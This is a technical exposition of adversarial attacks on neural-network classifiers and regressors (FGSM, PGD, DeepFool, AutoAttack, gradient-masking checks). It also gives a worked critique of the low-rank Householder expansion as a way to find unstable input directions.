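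Real classifiers behave similarly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that some adversarial perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and that the perturbations aligned less with that gradient as they grew larger.

Any perturbation that a search finds is within the budget, so the output change it causes is a lower bound on the worst-case sensitivity. The true worst case may be larger, and no search can rule that out.

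### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack takes a single step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input. If the loss were linear, this would be the worst perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget. For a classifier, the calculation goes as follows:

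1. Run the network on x and compute the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the correct class y.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. This is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class.
3. Multiply by Jᵀ, using one backward pass, to get the gradient with respect to the input.
4. Move every entry of x by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
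5. Clip the result to the range of valid inputs, such as 0 to 1 for pixels.

For example, if the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the logit gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The attack is meant to lower the first logit and raise the other two, especially the second.

For regression, one can replace the cross-entropy with the squared error ‖f(x + δ) − t‖², whose gradient is 2Jᵀ(f(x + δ) − t). The attack maximises the network's error if the target t is the true answer, or the change in its output if t is the original output f(x). In the second case, the gradient is zero at δ = 0, so FGSM needs a small random displacement first.

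In one test in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM is designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest perturbation, and that several smaller steps work better. When Balda and colleagues compared one-step and iterative attacks on their four classifiers, the iterative attacks generally fooled the networks more often, though sometimes only slightly.

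### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the multi-step version. (Despite the name, it climbs the loss. It descends the negative of the loss.)

1. Choose a random perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Take a step of size α. For an ℓ∞ budget, add α · sign(g) to δ. For an ℓ2 budget, add αg/‖g‖.
4. Project δ back to the budget. For ℓ∞, clip each entry to the range from −ε to ε. For ℓ2, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖ if it is longer than ε.
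5. Clip x + δ to the valid range. This cannot break the budget, because x is itself valid and clipping can only shorten δ.
6. Return to step 2, keeping a record of the δ with the highest loss so far.

Step 3 uses only the direction of the gradient, so the step has the same size whether the loss is steep or nearly flat.

We can apply these steps to a regression problem using the same toy network at (3, 3.1), with t = f(x), ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1. If the random start is δ = (0.1, −0.1), the second ReLU is on and the output changes by (0, 3). Multiplying this change by Jᵀ gives (90, −90), so the step is along (1, −1)/√2 and moves δ to (0.171, −0.171). Its length is now 0.241, which exceeds the budget, so the projection shortens it to (0.141, −0.141). The output change then has size 5.5, the largest possible within the budget.

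If the search starts at (0.05, 0.05) instead, the second ReLU is off and the gradient points along (1, 1). The search settles at (0.141, 0.141), where the output change is 0.28 and further steps do not increase it.

### Step size, iterations and restarts

When the search gets stuck like this, the usual remedy is to restart it from random points. In the toy example, about 28% of the starting points within the budget lead to the larger output change, so ten restarts find it about 96% of the time.

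Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The searches ended at many different points, in directions nearly perpendicular to one another, but the final losses were tightly clustered and had no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist. If only one starting point in a million led to such a maximum, 100,000 restarts would have about a 10% chance of finding it.

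The step size should be large enough for the search to cross the allowed region and small enough for it to settle. A common rule sets α to 2ε divided by the number of iterations, so the steps add up to the diameter of an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 networks designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks. In a version of PGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous move to each new one, a step of ε/4 most often gave the lowest adversarial accuracy.

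They also found that the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, unless the steps are extremely small, so an attack with 1,000 iterations is not necessarily stronger than one with 100. A sensible procedure is to try several step sizes, run each until the best loss levels off, and use the remaining computing time for restarts. For an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, for example, Johnson and Rim used 25 runs with a step size of 0.01 and 25 with 0.005, each with 500 iterations.

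### The distance to the decision boundary

PGD fixes the budget and maximises the damage. For a classifier, one can instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

The earlier estimate for an ℓ∞ budget extends to other norms. Let m again be the gap between the predicted class's logit and a rival's, and let w be the gradient of the rival's logit minus that of the predicted class's. To first order, a perturbation δ closes the gap by w·δ, and Hölder's inequality limits this to

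w·δ ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

and some δ always attains the limit. The smallest perturbation that closes the gap therefore has size

m / ‖w‖_q.

The ℓq norm is called the dual norm of ℓp. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other.

For a gap of 2 and a gradient difference of (3, 4), the ℓ2 distance is 2/5 = 0.4, and the perturbation is (0.24, 0.32). The ℓ∞ distance is 2/(3 + 4) ≈ 0.286, and the perturbation is (0.286, 0.286). Both perturbations reduce the gap to exactly zero if the logits are linear.

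With more than two classes, one calculates the distance for each competing class and takes the smallest. The nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest score. A class with a gap of 3 and a gradient difference of length 10 is 0.3 away in ℓ2, closer than the class in the example.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this estimate into an attack by repeating it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the ℓ2 version:

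1. At the current image, compute m and w for every rival class.
2. Choose the class with the smallest m/‖w‖.
3. Add (m/‖w‖²)w to the image, which moves it to the linearised boundary.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise return to step 1.

If the logits are affine, one step reaches the boundary. In a network the gradients change along the way, so the image may fall short. Suppose, for example, that the gap after moving a distance t in some direction is 2 − 5t + 3t². The linear estimate at t = 0 puts the boundary at 0.4, but it is at 0.667. DeepFool applies Newton's method for finding a root, and its successive positions are 0.4, 0.585 and 0.653. Here the positions approach the boundary without crossing it, so a practical version must overshoot slightly.

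As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes, DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest perturbation. Each step moves toward the boundary that looks nearest from the current image, which may not be the one nearest to the original.

Balda and colleagues measured how much the repetition matters. For their two MNIST networks, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.077 and 0.036 times the size of the image in ℓ∞, which is 26% and 6% more than the one-step estimates. For their two CIFAR-10 networks, it was 0.012 and 0.006, three times the one-step estimates. Curvature may not explain all of the difference, since DeepFool's perturbations may be larger than necessary. Their own iterative attack, which takes small steps of equal size, fooled the networks more often than DeepFool did.

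### When PGD becomes power iteration

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, gave precise conditions under which PGD on the output change is the same as power iteration:

- The network is piecewise affine, and every perturbation within the budget stays in the linear region of x.
- The attack maximises the ℓq norm of the change in the logits under an ℓp budget, where p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞.
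- The step size α tends to infinity.

When p = q = 2, a huge step makes the previous perturbation negligible, and the projection leaves δ = εv, where v is the unit vector along the latest gradient. Since the Jacobian J is constant, the output change is εJv, and the gradient of its length with respect to δ is JᵀJv/‖Jv‖. After the next step and projection, δ points along JᵀJv, as in power iteration. The search therefore converges to the top singular vector of J, and the size of the output change converges to εσ₁.

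Adversarial training trains a network on the perturbations that an attack finds. If the training objective is the ordinary loss plus λ times the largest output change, then under the three conditions the added term is λεσ₁, so training penalises the largest singular value of the Jacobian at each training input. For other norms, it penalises the Jacobian's operator norm, which is the largest ℓq output change per unit of ℓp input change. Where that norm is NP-hard to compute, the two procedures still take the same steps, but neither is certain to reach the maximum.

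Ordinary adversarial training does not meet these conditions, because it uses a finite step size, budgets that extend beyond one linear region, and usually the cross-entropy loss, where the prediction error, rather than Jv, determines the output direction. Roth and colleagues tested whether the connection holds anyway. They trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network in four ways: normally, on ten-step PGD examples, with a penalty on the Jacobian's largest singular value at the training images, and with a penalty on the largest singular values of the weight matrices. The ℓ2 budget was 1.75, the smallest at which PGD fooled the normally trained network on almost every image.

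They then computed the singular values of the last hidden layer's Jacobian at 200 test images and at their perturbed versions. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both greatly reduced the singular values, while the penalty on the weights had almost no effect. The adversarially trained and Jacobian-penalised networks were about equally hard to attack. Both methods lowered ordinary accuracy, to 83.6% and 84.6% respectively, from 93.5% with normal training.

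To measure the departure from linearity, Roth and colleagues moved away from test images by a vector z and calculated

‖φ(x + z) − φ(x) − Jz‖,

where φ is the output of the last hidden layer. In the normal network this error grew much faster, and the largest singular value rose with distance from the image. In the adversarially trained and Jacobian-penalised networks, the linear prediction stayed accurate up to the training budget, even in adversarial directions. Fewer of their ReLUs switched when the researchers added noise to test images, but the training made no such difference around random points of the input space.

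In all the trained networks, adversarial perturbations aligned most strongly with the top singular vectors, and this alignment weakened as the budget grew. The linear theory therefore describes PGD best on networks that training has made nearly linear. On a normally trained network with a budget of this size, a single Jacobian is a poorer guide, and recomputing the gradient helps more.

### AutoAttack

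Croce and Hein identify PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two common reasons it misses adversarial examples. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε and uses momentum. At each checkpoint, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the step was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the method searches widely at first and then refines its best points.

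When a network is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero. Suppose the correct logit is 120 higher than all the others. The other classes then have probabilities of about e⁻¹²⁰, or 10⁻⁵², which is smaller than any positive number that single-precision arithmetic can store. These probabilities round to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD cannot change the input. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in one published CIFAR-10 defence, and PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the logits by a constant.

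They therefore proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − z_r) / (z₁ − z₃).

Here z_y is the correct logit, z_r is the highest of the others, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the logits are 8, 6 and 3 and the first class is correct, the DLR is −2/5 = −0.4, and multiplying every logit by 100 does not change it. The DLR is positive only if the network misclassifies the input.

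With the cross-entropy loss, the fixed-step version of PGD that most often performed best reduced average adversarial accuracy on the 43 networks to 54.84%. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the DLR loss. Changing the loss had a larger effect than changing the step-size rule.

AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two attacks of other kinds.

| Component | How it searches | Effort per image |
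|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss | 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Aims at nine other classes in turn | 9 × 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary to each of nine classes | 9 × 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes, using the network's outputs but no gradients | 5,000 queries |

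An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The ensemble is useful because the attacks have different weaknesses. Huge logits can stop the cross-entropy attack but do not affect the DLR loss, and a network with useless gradients may still be vulnerable to Square Attack. The settings are fixed, so the result does not depend on how carefully someone tuned the attack.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower adversarial accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than 10%. They recommend it as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench also treats AutoAttack as a minimum test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covers more than 120 defences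 and lists the best known accuracy for each alongside the AutoAttack result.

Only part of AutoAttack applies to regression. Auto-PGD and Square Attack can maximise the output change directly, but FAB and the DLR loss require classes.

### A search that failed unnoticed

Johnson and Rim attacked their ordinary MNIST classifier under a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.1. PGD, with 20 runs of 1,000 steps each, succeeded on 9.79% of the test inputs, and AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01%.

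An estimate based on PGD would have put the adversarial accuracy at about 90%, when it was at most 71%. PGD gave this overestimate despite running 20,000 steps per image, while AutoAttack's three gradient-based components use at most 1,900 iterations in total. AutoAttack reached a success rate similar to PGD's, 11.08%, at a perturbation budget of only 0.075.

Johnson and Rim do not explain the gap, but they mention that large step sizes worked better for PGD, which may be a clue. In Croce and Hein's tests, a fixed step beat Auto-PGD mainly on networks where the extreme step of 2ε worked best. They attribute this to gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them. Researchers usually discuss gradient masking as a flaw of defences, but a very confident ordinary network could have it too.

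There are several standard checks for gradient masking:

- Count the entries of the gradient that are exactly zero, then divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and repeat the attack. If the attack improves, the original result was unreliable.
- Increase the budget until the attack should always succeed. With pixels from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can remain accurate.
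- Compare attacks of different strength. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, and random search should not succeed on many inputs where gradient attacks fail.
- Attack the network with adversarial examples made for another network. These should work less well than examples made for the network itself.

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a defence that fails the last check. Networks trained on FGSM examples resisted direct attacks better than they resisted attacks made without access to their gradients. Adding a random step to FGSM made the direct attack more effective. Johnson and Rim ran the same check on a network they had trained to resist attacks, at a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.075. Its accuracy was 94.94% under direct attack, 97.28% on examples made for a second network trained in the same way, and 98.47% on examples made for the ordinary network, in the order expected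 without gradient masking.

A regression network allows a more direct check of PGD. When ε is small enough that perturbations stay within one linear region, the largest output change is exactly εσ₁, which power iteration can estimate separately. If PGD finds a much smaller change, the search is at fault.

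## The low-rank Householder expansion

Power iteration and PGD find damaging directions by repeatedly differentiating the network. Rim and colleagues proposed reading candidate directions from the values inside the network at a single input. Their low-rank Householder expansion (LRHE) expresses a ReLU network as a fixed matrix plus a second matrix that depends on the input and has rank below the number of layers. They conjecture that adversarial examples originate in the second matrix.

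### ReLU as a projection

For a vector z, ReLU is the average of z and its entrywise absolute value:

ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2.

Taking absolute values does not change the length of z, so a mirror reflection can map z to |z|. A Householder reflection does this with the matrix I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity and v is a unit vector perpendicular to the mirror. The product vvᵀz is the part of z that lies along v, and subtracting it twice from z gives the mirror image.

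The right v points along |z| − z. This difference is 2n, where n holds the sizes of the negative entries of z and has zeros elsewhere, so v = n/‖n‖. Substituting the reflection into the average gives

ReLU(z) = (z + (I − 2vvᵀ)z)/2 = (I − vvᵀ)z.

ReLU therefore moves z halfway to its mirror image, which removes the part of z along v. For z = (3, −4, −3), n is (0, 4, 3) and v is (0, 0.8, 0.6). The part of z along v is −5v = (0, −4, −3), and removing it leaves (3, 0, 0), which equals ReLU(z). Reversing the sign of v does not change the result. If z has no negative entries, v is zero and the matrix is I.

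The factor of 2 is easy to misplace. A poster by Rim and colleagues prints ReLU as (I − 2vvᵀ)z, which is |z|.

### Substituting into every layer

Take a network with L weight matrices and a ReLU between each pair, and leave out the biases for now. Let z_ℓ be the vector that enters the ReLUs of layer ℓ, and v_ℓ the corresponding unit vector. Then

f(x) = W_L (I − v_{L−1}v_{L−1}ᵀ) W_{L−1} ⋯ W₂ (I − v₁v₁ᵀ) W₁ x.

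To multiply this out, choose either I or −vvᵀ from each bracket. Choosing I every time gives

F₀ = W_L W_{L−1} ⋯ W₁,

the linear network that remains after deleting every ReLU. F₀ is the same for all inputs. All the other terms contain at least one v, so they depend on x, and their sum is F_σ(x). The expansion is

f(x) = [F₀ + F_σ(x)] x.

Expanding the L − 1 brackets gives 2^(L−1) terms. Rim and colleagues count 2^L because they also give the last layer a correction matrix, but they set that matrix to zero, so half of their terms vanish.

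### Why the rank stays below the number of layers

A term that contains vvᵀ has rank 1, but the sum of many such terms could still have a high rank. The tsunami network has 17 convolutional layers, which would make 65,535 terms in F_σ. The case L = 3 shows why the rank nevertheless stays low:

F_σ = −W₃W₂v₁ v₁ᵀW₁ − W₃v₂ v₂ᵀW₂W₁ + W₃v₂ (v₂ᵀW₂v₁) v₁ᵀW₁.

The bracket in the third term is a single number, c. If φ₁ = W₃W₂v₁, φ₂ = W₃v₂, ψ₁ = W₁ᵀv₁ and ψ₂ = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀv₂, then

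F_σ = −φ₁ψ₁ᵀ − φ₂ψ₂ᵀ + c φ₂ψ₁ᵀ.

The third term reuses vectors from the first two. F_σ maps every input to a linear combination of φ₁ and φ₂, so its rank is at most 2.

In a deeper network, let j be the first layer at which a term contains vvᵀ and k the last. Everything between v_k and v_j collapses to a number, and the term is a multiple of φ_kψ_jᵀ, where

φ_ℓ = W_L ⋯ W_{ℓ+1} v_ℓ and ψ_ℓ = W₁ᵀ ⋯ W_ℓᵀ v_ℓ.

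One line of the 2024 proof swaps the two indices, but the line before it has them in the right order. There are only L − 1 vectors φ_ℓ, so F_σ has rank at most L − 1. For the tsunami network, F_σ is a 768 × 92,160 matrix, but its rank is at most 16. The rank can be lower at some inputs, for example when every ReLU in a layer is on and that layer's v is zero.

### Calculating the directions

In 2024, Rim and colleagues estimated the two sets of vectors by sampling 3L of the terms and computing a singular value decomposition of the results. Johnson and Rim give a more direct algorithm:

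1. Run the network on x. At each ReLU layer, record the correction r_ℓ = ReLU(z_ℓ) − z_ℓ, the post-activation minus the pre-activation.
2. For the output basis, push r_ℓ forward through the remaining weight matrices, W_{ℓ+1} to W_L, without applying any ReLUs.
3. For the input basis, push r_ℓ back through the transposes, W_ℓᵀ to W₁ᵀ, again without ReLUs.

The correction r_ℓ is the vector n from the derivation, so it is a multiple of v_ℓ, and the results are multiples of φ_ℓ and ψ_ℓ. For an example with three inputs and one output, let W₁ be the identity and let

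W₂ = [1, 2, 0; −1, 0, 1] and W₃ = [1, 1].

At x = (3, −4, −3), the algorithm gives the following.

| Layer | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Correction | Pushed forward | Pushed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −4, −3) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 3) | 11 | (0, 4, 3) |
| 2 | (3, −3) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | (−3, 0, 3) |

The network outputs 3, but without its ReLUs it would output F₀x = −11. The difference, 14, is the sum of the two corrections pushed forward. For a network of any depth, the corrections pushed forward add up to F_σ(x)x, because each one carries the effect of a single layer's ReLUs through an otherwise linear network.

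The calculation involves no differentiation with respect to the input, as Johnson and Rim stress, but step 3 performs the same multiplications as a backward pass without the ReLU masks. Finding the input basis therefore takes not much less computation than finding ordinary gradients. Its advantage is that it needs no iteration.

Johnson and Rim point out that neither basis consists of singular vectors of F_σ. The bases identify the space containing the singular vectors, but not the direction in that space that F_σ amplifies most. To find that direction, Rim and colleagues computed every term of the tsunami network's expansion and projected it onto the estimated bases. Johnson and Rim call the full sum prohibitive, so they work with the basis vectors instead.

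F_σ can be computed without evaluating the full sum. With the vectors v_ℓ held fixed, a linear pass with the factors I − vvᵀ gives F(x)u for any vector u, and a pass without them gives F₀u. The difference is F_σu. Repeating this for L − 1 perpendicular vectors that span the input basis determines all of F_σ, and a singular value decomposition of the L − 1 results gives its singular values. For the tsunami network, this takes 16 pairs of passes instead of a sum of 65,535 terms.

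### Exact at the input, but not the Jacobian

To apply the expansion to perturbations, Rim and colleagues calculate the vectors v_ℓ at x and reuse them for x + δ, which replaces the network with the fixed matrix F(x) = F₀ + F_σ(x). They state that this linear map agrees with the network "up to first order" near x. That would require F(x) to be the network's Jacobian at x, but in general F(x) is not the Jacobian.

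The vector z = (3, −4, −3) is enough to test the claim. Adding the perturbation (0, 0.3, −0.4) gives (3, −3.7, −3.4). No entry changes sign, and ReLU still returns (3, 0, 0), so the true change in the output is zero. The frozen matrix removes only the component of the perturbation along v = (0, 0.8, 0.6). That component is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, so the whole perturbation passes through and the predicted change has length 0.5.

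Shrinking the perturbation does not make the first-order approximation valid. At a thousandth of the size, the predicted change is 0.0005 and the true change is still zero. The error of a first-order approximation must shrink faster than the perturbation, but here it shrinks only in proportion to it.

The error arises because I − vvᵀ blocks too few directions. The Jacobian of ReLU at this z is the diagonal matrix Σ with entries 1, 0 and 0, which blocks every change to the second and third units, while I − vvᵀ blocks only one combination of those changes. In general, if k units in a layer are off, Σ blocks k independent directions and I − vvᵀ blocks at most one, so the two are equal only if k is 0 or 1. Johnson and Rim's MNIST classifier has a layer of 1,024 units. If half of them are off, the frozen expansion lets through 511 independent directions that the real layer blocks.

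The vector v also varies within a linear region, because it depends on how negative each pre-activation is as well as on which ones are negative. As x moves, v changes direction, and the true derivative includes the effect of this change. *One Reflection Suffice* (Mathiasen and Hvilshøj, 2020) derives such a Jacobian for a related purpose, which is to replace long products of fixed reflections with one reflection whose v is recalculated for each input. The Jacobian contains the reflection matrix plus further terms due to the changing v.

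A half-turn of the plane, which sends x to −x, is a simple case. A reflection with v along x gives the correct output at every x. If v is then held fixed at its value for x = (1, 0), the reflection leaves a sideways step of (0, 0.1) unchanged, while the half-turn reverses it.

Errors of this kind affect the whole network. In the three-layer example above, the frozen slope is

F(x) = (1, 0.72, −0.96).

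Multiplying the frozen map by x = (3, −4, −3) gives the correct output, 3. But the true Jacobian is (1, 0, 0), because only the first unit is on in each hidden layer. The frozen map overstates the worst-case sensitivity by 56% and assigns nonzero sensitivity to two inputs that have no effect.

It can also miss real sensitivity. Consider

y = max(0, 1 + u) + 2 max(0, −1 − u) + max(0, −1 + u)

at u = 0. Only the first ReLU is on, so the true slope is 1. The two inactive units have equal pre-activations, which makes v = (0, 1, 1)/√2. A small change in u moves them in opposite directions, so v does not block the change. The frozen slope is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

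Both papers qualify the claim. Rim and colleagues correctly note that the frozen ReLU matches the original for positive entries but "does not preserve the pattern of zeros", unlike some other linearisations. This contradicts the statement of first-order agreement just before it. An abstract for the University of Washington's *UW Data Science Seminar* (2025) more cautiously calls the expansion "a certain linearization" about an input.

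The frozen expansion is accurate for perturbations that change all the negative pre-activations of a layer by the same factor, since v then stays the same. Scaling the whole input of a network without biases is one example. Johnson and Rim say that the expansion is first-order accurate in a cone around the input, but the directions that leave v unchanged do not usually fill a cone. For z = (3, −4, −3) they form a plane, and for any small step off that plane, the expansion's error equals the length of the step's component perpendicular to the plane.

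They also attribute the method's limits to perturbations that cross many activation boundaries. The perturbation of (0, 0.3, −0.4) crosses none and the method still has an error, so staying inside one linear region does not remove it.

Johnson and Rim support the expansion with a theorem from *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021), whose networks use reflections as activation functions, with v learned in training. The theorem concerns continuous piecewise linear functions that multiply by an orthogonal (length-preserving) matrix on each side of a boundary. The two matrices must differ by a Householder reflection. Johnson and Rim take this as evidence that the expansion follows the network's structure.

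The theorem does not cover ReLU, because setting entries to zero does not preserve lengths. It does apply to |z|, but there the reflecting vector is perpendicular to the boundary, so it points along the axis of the one unit that switches, whereas the expansion's v is a mixture of all the inactive units in the layer.

Johnson and Rim's own analysis of switching is closer to what the theorem describes. If unit i of layer ℓ turns off and nothing else changes, the Jacobian changes by a rank-1 matrix whose input direction is the gradient of that unit's pre-activation with respect to x. This is exact, but it gives one direction per unit rather than one per layer.

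### Biases, leaky ReLUs and max-pooling

With biases, each layer computes W_ℓz + b_ℓ, so F₀ and F_σ become affine maps. Their matrices are the same products as before, so the rank bound still holds for them, but the vectors v_ℓ depend on the biases because the pre-activations do.

The output basis is best computed without the biases. Johnson and Rim push the corrections forward through the full affine layers and note that the biases shift the result out of the space that F_σ can reach, but they assume that the matrix part is large enough for this not to matter. In the toy network of the first section, however, the bias can cancel the correction entirely. At (3, 4) the ReLUs receive 7 and −1, so the correction is (0, 1). Multiplying by the output weights gives (0, 30), and adding the output layer's bias of −30 gives (0, 0). The input basis does not have this problem because it uses only the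 transposed weights.

A leaky ReLU with slope s for negative entries equals

((1 + s)/2) z + ((1 − s)/2) |z| = (I − (1 − s)vvᵀ) z.

In the 2024 appendix, the function is (1 − β)z + β|z|, so s = 1 − 2β, but the matrix is I − βvvᵀ. The appendix defines v as a unit vector, so the coefficient should be 2β.

The tsunami network has s = 1/2 and β = 1/4. For z = (3, −4, −3), the correct formula gives (3, −2, −1.5), but the printed one gives (3, −3, −2.25), as a slope of 3/4 would. The error affects the singular values of F_σ but not the directions φ_ℓ and ψ_ℓ or the rank bound. The difference between post-activation and pre-activation already has the right factor.

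Leaky units also reduce the frozen map's error. With s = 1/2, the perturbation (0, 0.3, −0.4) causes a true change of length 0.25, while the frozen map still predicts 0.5.

Max-pooling is neither linear nor a ReLU, so Rim and colleagues replace the layer with a fixed matrix that selects the entries that are largest in their groups at x. This matrix matches the pooling layer's true Jacobian as long as the same entries remain largest. The drawback is that F₀ now depends on x through the choice of entries.

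Johnson and Rim instead rewrite the maximum with ReLUs:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) + ReLU(b − a).

The first two terms add up to a. The third adds b − a if b is larger. Larger groups take several rounds of pairwise comparison, so a 2 × 2 window needs two extra ReLU layers. Their MNIST classifier has three ReLU layers and two 2 × 2 pooling layers, which gives seven basis vectors in total.

The rewriting changes the expansion but not the function that the network computes. Take a = 4 and b = 1. The three ReLUs receive 4, −4 and −3, so v is again (0, 0.8, 0.6). The frozen map is 0.72a + 1.12b, which correctly equals 4 at this point. But its coefficient on b is larger than its coefficient on a, even though small changes in b have no effect on the maximum.

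Johnson and Rim mention a shorter form, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b − a), which is valid when a and b are non-negative. For this pair, the short form has only one inactive unit, and its frozen map is a, which is correct. The fixed part also differs, because deleting the ReLUs leaves a + b in the long form and b in the short one. Two exact descriptions of the same function can therefore have different F₀, F_σ and basis vectors. Johnson and Rim use the long form because it does not require the pooling inputs to be non-negative.

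### Instability when F₀ is well behaved

If F₀ strongly amplified some direction, a singular value decomposition would reveal that direction, and it would be the same for every input. Adversarial perturbations generally vary with the input, which is why Rim and colleagues examine F_σ.

Let d₁ be the largest singular value of F_σ(x) and ξ₁ the corresponding input direction. By the triangle inequality,

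‖F(x)ξ₁‖ ≥ d₁ − ‖F₀‖,

where ‖F₀‖ is the largest singular value of F₀. Suppose that ‖F₀‖ is 1 and d₁ is 200. A step of 0.005 along ξ₁ then changes the output of the frozen map by at least 0.005 × 199 ≈ 1, while F₀ alone would change it by at most 0.005.

The argument holds only if d₁ is much larger than ‖F₀‖, so a large d₁ alone is not enough. In the toy network at (3, 4), F₀ and F_σ each have a largest singular value of 42.4, but they nearly cancel, and their sum has a largest singular value of only 1.41. Here F_σ makes the network stable by switching off a sensitive unit.

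The inequality is correct for the frozen map. Rim and colleagues then infer that the network must be unstable too, because the frozen map approximates it. This step does not follow. Consider

f(x) = 100 max(0, x − 2) − 100 max(0, x − 1)

at x = 0. Both ReLUs are off, and f is exactly zero for every x below 1. Deleting the ReLUs leaves a constant, so F₀ has slope 0. The pre-activations are −2 and −1, which gives v = (2, 1)/√5 and a slope of −60 for F_σ. All the conditions of the argument hold, and the network is perfectly flat. A large d₁ is a reason to try a perturbation along ξ₁ on the real network, not proof that the perturbation will do damage.

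### The experiment with random weights

Rim and colleagues checked the algebra on an untrained network with seven layers of 30 units, drawing every weight from a standard normal distribution. The network was small enough for them to compute every term of F_σ individually. They summed the terms at a random input and found six singular values above rounding error, which equals the limit of L − 1. The singular vectors spanned the same space as the sampled basis vectors. This confirms the theorem and the sampling method but does not test for instability.

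For that, they changed the distribution of the weights. They set part of each matrix to zero and drew the other entries from a normal distribution with mean −B and standard deviation 1. (The text and the printed formula disagree about which entries are zero.) Their aim was to imitate a trained network, since the usual starting weights tend to give a stable one. They then compared the largest singular values of the two parts,

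R = ‖F_σ(x)‖ / ‖F₀‖,

in 100 random networks at each setting. They varied B from 0 to 2 with 30 units per layer, and the number of units from 10 to 50 with B = 0.6.

R easily exceeded 200. It was largest at a bias of about 0.8 and usually modest when B was zero or large. R tended to be higher in wider networks. By the triangle inequality, R = 200 means that the frozen map amplifies some direction at least 199 times as much as F₀ amplifies any direction.

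These ratios compare two matrices and do not involve the network's output at a perturbed input. The design also makes the frozen map especially unreliable. After the first ReLU layer, all hidden values are zero or positive, so weights with a negative mean make most pre-activations negative. Many units are then off, and this is when I − vvᵀ differs most from the true derivative. Some of these networks may have been highly unstable, but R does not separate them from networks that were nearly flat.

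### What the low rank means

The rank bound applies to F_σ, the difference between the frozen map and the network without ReLUs. It does not apply to the frozen map itself, since F₀ can have full rank. It also does not apply to the Jacobian or to the difference between the Jacobian and F₀, which can have a much higher rank because each inactive unit contributes its own direction.

Rim and colleagues mention approximating each ReLU layer with a higher-rank matrix. Splitting a layer's inactive units into g groups, each with its own v, would block g directions per layer and raise the bound to g(L − 1). With one group per inactive unit, the frozen map becomes the true Jacobian, but the correction is no longer low-rank. In a wide network, one usually has to choose between a low rank and first-order accuracy.

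A low-rank correction is also easy to obtain. For any function f, any matrix F₀ and any nonzero x,

f(x) = [F₀ + (f(x) − F₀x)xᵀ/‖x‖²] x,

and the second matrix has rank 1. It is exact at x and useless for finding adversarial perturbations, because its only input direction is x itself. What sets the Householder expansion apart is the particular directions it selects. For a ten-class classifier, whose Jacobian has rank at most 10 anyway, the low rank is unremarkable: the bound for Johnson and Rim's network is 7.

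One reason to expect the selected directions to matter is that the first input vector, W₁ᵀr₁, points in the direction that most quickly reduces the total squared size of the negative pre-activations in the first layer. A step along it pushes inactive units towards switching on, giving the most weight to those furthest below zero. This is only roughly true for deeper layers, because the backward multiplication ignores the ReLUs in between.

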